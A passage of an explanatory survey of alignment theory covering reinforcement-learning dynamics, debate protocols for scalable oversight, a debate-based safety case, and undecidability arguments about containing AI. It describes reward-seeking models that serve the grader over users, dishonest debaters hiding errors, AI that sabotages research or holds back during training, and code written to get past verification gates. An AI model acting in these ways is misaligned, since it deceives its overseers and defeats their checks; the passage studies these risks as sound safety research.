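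The Price equation is true by definition for any change in probabilities, so the experiment could not have refuted it, which makes the match less impressive. Computing ω also requires the model from both before and after the step. The experiment does show that a limited sample of replies is enough for a good estimate, and that the formula can attribute a change to selection. An experiment could not have refuted the classical generalisation bound either, but the Price equation is far more informative about what happened.

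A forecast can fail, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one. Its developers predicted how behaviours would change in reinforcement learning from the model as it stood after SFT. They used how common each behaviour was at that point, π, and how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives, g. The log-odds of the behaviour then grow at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

A rare behaviour grows slowly at first because training can reward it only when the model produces it. If g stays the same, a behaviour that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. The developers fitted a single learning constant to one run and applied it to the others. They report that this predicted the outcome better than the starting frequencies alone, and that frequencies could change dramatically during training.

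### Varied training and reward-seeking

On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

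If a model trains for 10,000 episodes in 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practiced in up to 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, that falls to about 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can improve in every episode in either case.

An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached this prediction with a toy model. The prediction requires that reasoning about reward gives the trained model an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post also makes several other assumptions that it calls unrealistic, such as that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the model when it does think about reward. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore strengthen useful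 general skills as well as the worrying one, reasoning about reward, and the theory alone does not show which will grow more.

Apollo Research reports that experiments confirmed the framework across several training pipelines and models. These results support the decomposition, but the prediction about variety needs a separate test that trains copies of one model with the same computing budget, some on few environments and others on many. *Physics of RL* proposed a similar experiment on small models. Researchers would first teach a model to reason about reward some of the time, then check whether more varied training requires less of this initial reasoning.

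Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in much more than the variety of their training, so the conflicting results neither support nor refute the prediction.

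## Debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them

Training an AI on people's judgements works only while people can tell good work from bad. If an AI writes more code than a reviewer has time to check, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the code works. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI look for mistakes in the work and argue with the first in front of a human judge.

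Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each AI for winning, which encourages it to expose the other's errors. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or compare every destination.

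The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical question and ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

### What a limited judge can decide

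The theory replaces the human judge with a program whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. Computer scientists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and longer debates let the same judge decide larger classes.

| Debate | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works it out alone | P |
| Alice makes one statement | Some statement convinces the judge | NP |
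| Alice speaks, then Bob | Alice has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns grows polynomially with the question | Alice has a winning statement at each of her turns, whatever Bob says at his | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as large sudoku puzzles. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

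Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in debate gives the right answer. By a textbook result, any question in PSPACE can be written in the form "is there an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …, such that the judge accepts?" Alice argues for yes and chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, while Bob argues for no and chooses the rest. The player arguing for the right answer can always win, whatever the other player chooses.

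A debate about counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | Her claims about the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 1–8 has 4, 9–16 has 3 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 9–12 has 1, 13–16 has 2 |
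| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 13–14 has 1, 15–16 has 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob disputes the claim about 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range up to a billion, the debate takes only about 30 rounds. But to tell which half contains the lie, Bob has to know how many primes are in it. If the range runs up to a number with hundreds of digits, no computer could count them. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to achieve anything like it.

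### Faults that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that experiments with human debaters had revealed a serious weakness in debate. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into parts so that both debaters knew there was a mistake somewhere but neither could find it. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the obfuscated arguments problem with an example from Barnes. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test to learn that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has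 to pick a range that does, then the right tenth of that range, and so on. He would need to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

An honest debater could make the same argument about a number that really is prime, and the judge couldn't tell the difference. The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor x. But neither Barnes and Christiano's human debaters nor trained AI systems have unlimited computing power.

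### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for debaters with limited computing power. The original framework could require an honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The new protocols require only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many. They also cover AI systems that behave randomly, which the 2018 method for checking simulations did not.

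Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob either accepts it or points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide an error in a vague claim about a large range of numbers, because she has to write out her check of each number.

If a step is random, Alice states its probability, and the debaters generate the random number together so that neither controls it. When Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by repeating the step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version whose formula requires about 20 million repetitions even in the easiest case. If the step is a question for a person, the person would have to be asked about 20 million times. People writing proofs like this rarely try to keep the constants in their formulas small, so a practical version might need far fewer repetitions.

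The judge may need to read very little of the record. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a circuit of about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that name the gate and three more for its output and two inputs. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it limits the judge's work but not theirs.

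The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the argument must be long. An AI that wrote a large program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters expanded only the part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

Code review illustrates why it helps to expand only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose an AI submits a large change to a program, and a reviewing AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer disputes a single library call, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. A person can quickly check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

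This fails if the reviewer can't find the bug. But an experienced reviewer can often estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, builds on this idea. (The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem.) Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
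2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and they return to step 2.
5. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the last one.

In each round, Alice scores

weight × direction × (probability implied by Bob's new estimates − Bob's earlier probability)

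The direction is +1 if Alice said Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 otherwise. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the implied probability. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, proportional to the probability Bob gives to her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

The weights depend on how stable the argument has to be. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. The weight grows by a factor of ρ each round.

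Suppose that a change to a program counts as working if it would pass at least three of four slow tests. If it would pass all four, two of the results have to be wrong before the verdict changes, which makes the argument 2-stable. With one round of subclaims, the weights are 1/4 for the starting payment, 1/2 for the middle round and 1 for the person's verdict. Alice claims that the change works. Her average scores are:

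| Situation | Start | Middle | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change works, and Bob is honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The change works. Bob gives it 20%, then gives each test 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The change works. Bob gives it 20%, then gives each test 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| The change fails two tests, but nobody knows which. Bob gives it 0% and each test 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
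| The change works, but the argument needs all of 1,000 steps to be right. Bob gives it 20% and each step 99.92% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0008 | about 0.05 |

In the second row, Bob contradicts himself, and Alice gets half of the 0.8 difference. In the third, his claims are consistent. To claim that the change is only 20% likely to work, he has to claim an 80% chance that two of the four tests fail, which lowers his stated chance of each test passing to 60%. The person then finds that the test passes. In both cases, Bob loses more by lying than the 0.25 he would lose by being honest.

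The fourth row is an obfuscated argument. Bob can't find the fault, but he doesn't need to, because Alice doesn't know which tests fail either. She can't tell whether 50% is too high or too low for any one test, so on average she earns nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved general versions of both results. Completeness means that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument can guarantee an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times she breaks down a claim. Soundness means that a dishonest Alice can't do as well, because for any strategy she uses, Bob has one that holds her average score to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

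The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be sound. In the last row of the table, Alice is honest but her argument is unstable. Bob can be badly wrong about the main claim while being off by less than a tenth of a percentage point on each step, so Alice's correct argument earns far less than 0.25, and developers would treat it as a failure. The protocol is still safe because a false argument with the same structure fails too.

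The guarantee requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, which could take exponential computing power to find. It therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find one.

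Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that he couldn't counter. One reply to a reader's question about this explained that the theory is meant for two copies of the same model or two similar models, and that Bob might be given access to Alice's thoughts.

### How much of the problem this solves

Barnes praised the 2025 paper's mathematics, but wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She thought its title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, was a bit misleading. (The 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.)

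Barnes's original question was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. A judge can always stay safe by rejecting both, and Barnes said she had never denied this. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

For instance, the proof that a test for prime numbers works is long, and one false lemma would invalidate it, just as one error about the ten ranges would invalidate Alice's claim. But debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a particular lemma is true, whereas nobody can quickly tell whether a range contains a factor. Barnes wanted a protocol that would accept arguments like the proof and reject arguments like Alice's.

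One reply was that the paper should still significantly change the views of people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only a protocol's usefulness. The paper's announcement had already credited Barnes with raising the need for stability, and acknowledged that it was still unclear whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The two sides therefore disagreed more about the result's importance than about its content.

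They also agreed that experiments should come next. In one suggested experiment, the debaters would argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Such questions would test whether debaters can find stable arguments when the evidence is a matter of taste.

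### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that covers the same problems and is easier to run. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some statement, and she lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the statement, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26% chance of catching her, without knowing which papers are the problem.

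If Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the statement, a single mistake could change the verdict, and checking one of those 50 at random would find it only 2% of the time. Under the new rules, Alice loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to such mistakes. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

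Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of times Alice breaks down her claim. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 300 repetitions would miss a lie less than 1% of the time. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³ checks, or nearly a million.

The guarantee holds for each question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy may have to depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and such a strategy is harder to train.

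Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. Even with an honest Bob, finding the flaw takes a number of queries proportional to ρ^d. For an argument in which every step must be right, ρ is as large as the number of steps, so debate offers no shortcut. Many mathematical proofs are like this, which supports Barnes's view that the hardest cases remain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

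Another possibility is to use only one AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents methods by which it can prove its answer to a limited judge. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work if errors in a small fraction of the human answers can't change the result, or if the answers have a certain algebraic structure. It is hard to see why people's judgements would have such a structure.

### Training models to debate

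Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a version of prover-estimator debate to train language models on multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models stood in for the human judge. Over up to 100 training iterations, the models debated each question three times. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every iteration and the prover after every fifth.

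The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly improve either, although training the largest for 120 iterations took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%.

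The paper's abstract reports that the models settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. But the results look more like a failure to learn. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point hardly changed during training, so the prover can't have moved far towards any new strategy. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes.

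They add that their results do not refute the protocol. Their debates were short and did not deliberately test obfuscation. But the experiment shows that incentives that work in theory may give a small model a signal too weak and noisy to learn from.

Simpler debates have had mixed results. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, such as a text only the debaters can read. Studies that gave debaters little or no such advantage had not found the same benefit. Barnes wants experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether the judges get the right answer very reliably, because a method can beat a baseline by a significant margin and still be wrong too often.

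### Judges who make mistakes

The theorems assume that the judge's answers are correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: an early claim meant to anchor the reader, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. The tricks moved judgements towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick.

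Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the trick, as debate is supposed to encourage it to do.

Systematic mistakes by judges won't average out during training, as random ones should. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, one commenter imagined judges who always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover could choose subclaims that exploit this habit. The estimator would then have to either disagree with the judges or contradict himself, losing points either way. The respondent called this a big issue and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

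Holland and colleagues raise a different concern, that an honest debater can still choose which true things to mention. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict, but the debate has also influenced the judge's beliefs about the cause, which nobody asked about.

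### A safety case built on debate

The most detailed plan for using these theorems is a safety case sketch from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch, by Buhl and colleagues, covers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. They describe it as the first such sketch to rely mainly on theory about training instead of on test results.

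The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and developers reset the data centre. Another copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Developers would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
- An AI that plays it well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
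- The share of errors stays small after release, because debate training continues.
- That share is too small to cause serious harm in this setting.

A theorem about debate mainly supports the second claim. The first also requires evidence that the AI isn't deliberately avoiding good strategies, such as objections it doesn't want people to learn about. Nobody knows how to get such evidence reliably. The paper also leaves the evidence for stability blank. According to the paper, good human input will probably be one of the hardest parts, and developers probably couldn't make a strong case of this kind today.

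The sketch also assumes that true answers have good arguments, but a researcher's sense of which experiment to run next may be hard to justify step by step. The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, before that protocol was published, but it could use other protocols instead.

The gaps in the sketch became research problems, including how to detect an AI that holds back during training, how to design protocols that tolerate systematic human error, and how to stop an AI from doing harm through a series of choices that each look acceptable. The institute invited outside researchers to collaborate and offered non-profits and academics grants of up to £200,000.

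These proposals have clearly influenced research, but there is little evidence that they have changed how companies train released models. Li and colleagues mention DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical reasoning, as an example of large-scale training that resembles debate. In its training, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Li and colleagues do not claim that its developers used any of the theorems.

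## Undecidability and claims that safe AI is impossible

Debate helps a person judge one answer at a time. A much stronger safeguard would be a program that examines an AI system before anyone runs it and reports whether it will ever do harm. Theorems from 1936 and 1953 imply that no program can do this for every possible system. It does not follow that nobody can make a powerful AI safe, though some writers have concluded this.

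### From halting to harm

Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for a given program and input. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

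In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can always tell which is which. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

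1. Run T on I, in isolation.
2. Do something that harms people.

For any program T, one can write a new program that does harm exactly when T stops. A checker that could tell whether any given program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can always stop such a machine when it would do harm and let it run when it would not.

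Even very short programs can be hard to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that the safe stays shut would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unsolved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

### One program or every program

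The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a particular program may still be provably safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have proved that an entire operating system was implemented correctly.

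A checker can also be useful if it rejects some safe programs, as long as it doesn't accept unsafe ones. The Linux operating system lets people add small programs to its core through a system called eBPF. A verifier first examines each program and accepts it only if it can prove the program safe. It also rejects some safe programs, which developers then have to rewrite.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any consistent framework for checking a sufficiently general AI will fail to certify some safe systems. That limit is acceptable to a developer, who needs only one certified system.

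Alfonseca and colleagues argue that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change cannot be so restricted. Researchers at CSER reply that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. This reply is weaker than it was in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run their own code, but a gatekeeper can still refuse any code it cannot check.

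The practical conclusion of the 2021 paper is also much milder than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, users of approximate methods will have to accept an error rate that is above zero but as small as they like.

### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem and propose that developers build systems only from components and operations they have proved safe, instead of trying to check an arbitrary finished system. They would also require the system to always stop, because nobody can judge the output of a program that never finishes.

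A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. In principle, someone could therefore check it by trying every input. But a 100-character prompt, at 8 bits per character, has 2⁸⁰⁰ (roughly 10²⁴¹) possible versions, which is far too many to try.

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter as a more practical option. A judge function checks each output, and the system substitutes a harmless default for any output that fails. If the judge function is correct, the combined system is aligned by construction. They acknowledge that writing this function is the main difficulty.

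The halting problem returns when a system runs in a loop. A language model keeps writing until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An agent runs the model inside another loop, and approving each output separately does not guarantee that the whole sequence is acceptable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, proposes a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Another option is to penalize the agent for running too long by more than any reward it could earn. The 2024 version adds that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

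Defenders of the impossibility claim can answer that nobody builds learned systems from parts proved safe. A stack of layers that each halt will also halt, but harmlessness doesn't carry over from parts to wholes in this way, because a single multiplication is neither harmful nor harmless, and what a network does depends on billions of numbers set during training. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) wrote in a draft of their paper that people sensibly trust ordinary software without a proof, but that machine learning makes it harder to assume a superintelligent system would be equally safe.

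This answer is a good objection to Melo and colleagues' recipe, but has little to do with undecidability. Checking a network with a fixed size and input length is a decidable problem, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it takes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder still for one idealised kind of transformer.

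### Rulebooks for programs written by AI

Pérez-Acle's theorem concerns a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI submits and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper uses a rulebook, and every program the rulebook covers must come with finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem covers three rules and assumes that the programs can express any computation and have no limit on time or memory.

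| Rule | Can a rulebook cover exactly the programs that break it? | Can a rulebook cover exactly the programs that obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, because the evidence is the step at which the action happens | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

For the first rule, Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

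A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right must sometimes take about that long. Otherwise, a program could run the checker on its own code, do the opposite of what the checker predicts, and still finish in time.

Programs like these seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 64 steps caught all but two of the unsafe ones, and 128 steps caught them all. Seven of the eight gatekeepers failed every time on programs written to defeat them. The eighth, which ran each program for the whole time limit, was always right.

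The main theorem therefore doesn't apply to a company that runs AI-written code in a sandbox with a time limit. The result about time limits does constrain a real design, since it rules out a quick check that is never wrong and never abstains. This matters most if the AI that writes the code may be trying to get past the check. Pérez-Acle recommends rules that a program can satisfy with a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

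### Gates for systems that change themselves

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate should accept an unlimited number of good changes over time while keeping the total risk from bad ones finite. Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot do both if good and bad changes overlap in its input features and its rate of accepting bad changes on the nth proposal falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, with p above 1. The proof also requires a technical limit on how different the two groups are.

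If the features of good and bad changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, a classifier that accepts only one bad change in a million can accept at most about 87 good changes in a million. If the curves were five standard deviations apart, the limit would be about 600,000. Whether the theorem matters for a real gate therefore depends on how well the classifier can tell good changes from bad. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three systems, which would make a classifier almost useless.

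The limit does not apply to a gate that proves each change safe. Scrivens's version accepts only changes that stay within a calculated distance of settings already known to be safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted about 35% of good changes. The safety guarantee in that test depended on an estimate of how quickly the model's behaviour could change. The theorem also counts accepted changes regardless of how much each one improves the system.

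### Advice that also helps an attacker

A chatbot often cannot tell who it is helping. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they feared a coworker would do this to them, it listed the likely tactics.

Their theorem models the problem as a game in which whatever a defender gains, an attacker loses. An AI gives advice, and the following cannot all be true:

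- The AI always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his best strategy.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It covers all games of this kind except those with certain coincidences in their payoffs. In the games it covers, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can calculate the attacker's by solving linear equations.

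Mattsson and colleagues also give an example in which a defender divides guards between two sites and an attacker chooses one to attack. The attack's strength is half the guards' combined strength. A coin toss decides a tie at the left site, and the defender wins a tie at the right site. Guards with strengths 5, 4, 3 and 2 can be split evenly, with 5 + 2 at one site and 4 + 3 at the other. The attacker should choose the left site with probability 2/3 if an even split exists, and with probability 1/2 if not. With hundreds of guards of very different strengths, finding out whether an even split exists can take an enormous amount of computation. If advice shows the defender an even split, the attacker also learns from it that one exists.

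The attacker gains less from the advice than one might infer from the theorem. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a defender who follows her best strategy averages at least 1/3 when an even split exists, whatever the attacker knows. The advice only helps him keep her from averaging more than 1/3.

The theorem does identify a real choice for developers, who can avoid the tradeoff by giving up the third condition. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, asking questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an attacker, or encrypting the advice. Anthropic was already limiting a new model to selected organisations in April 2026, six months before the paper, so the theorem did not start this practice.

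### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

The example with the guards restricts the AI only if the attacker could not have found his best strategy alone. That requires P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The main theorem needs a similar unproved assumption to imply anything about advice. The undecidability theorems need no such assumption. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an AI system can also contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

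Assumptions of this sort can turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every method takes time exponential in n in the worst case. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model found and Anthropic formalised in Lean.

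The refutation does not seem to have invalidated any theorem in alignment research. The proofs by Alfonseca, Pérez-Acle, Scrivens and Mattsson do not use the hypothesis, and P ≠ NP is still open. The refutation therefore only illustrates what could happen to a result that assumes computational hardness.

A change in theory can also make little difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store a larger input. Theorems that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but the algorithm won't solve any real problem faster. For the same reason, a proof that checking networks is hard in the worst case is weak evidence about the networks people want to check.

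### Who the theorems persuaded

The 2021 theorem most clearly influenced public argument. CSER's researchers wrote their response because many popular accounts presented the theorem as proof that nobody can design a complex AI without unintended consequences. The press coverage included the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Alfonseca was more cautious in an article by Yuan (2021), saying that the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever builds an AI as general as a person.

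Some later papers go much further. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims that its theorems rule out debate, interpretability research and automated safety checks as safety methods, and leave "no computational escape routes". It treats as catastrophic any method that needs a universal approximator, a type of network that can imitate almost any function. But a trained network computes only one of those functions, which may be safe even if others are dangerous. Großmann also argues that alignment is not solvable, but grants that the hardness results describe worst cases and that narrow alignment problems may have solutions.

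There is much less evidence that undecidability changed researchers' plans. Melo and colleagues use it to argue for building safety into a system's design, but they present the argument as support for a position Max Tegmark and Stephen Omohundro had already taken. Pérez-Acle reuses Alfonseca and colleagues' proof as a starting point for new theorems. None of them reports abandoning a method because of the halting problem.

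## Errors in published proofs

Most of the disputes so far have been about whether a correct theorem applies to real AI systems, but sometimes the theorem itself is wrong. In one case, researchers rewrote a paper around a new theorem within two weeks, and about six weeks later two readers found that the theorem's proof failed.

### Translating one mind's concepts into another's

John Wentworth and David Lorell study when an AI system's concepts can be translated into a person's. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas, and Alice's hidden variable is the temperature. She wants to be sure that anyone who knew Bob's hidden variable could work out hers. Her variable has to meet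 two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once she knows it, one region tells her nothing more about the other.
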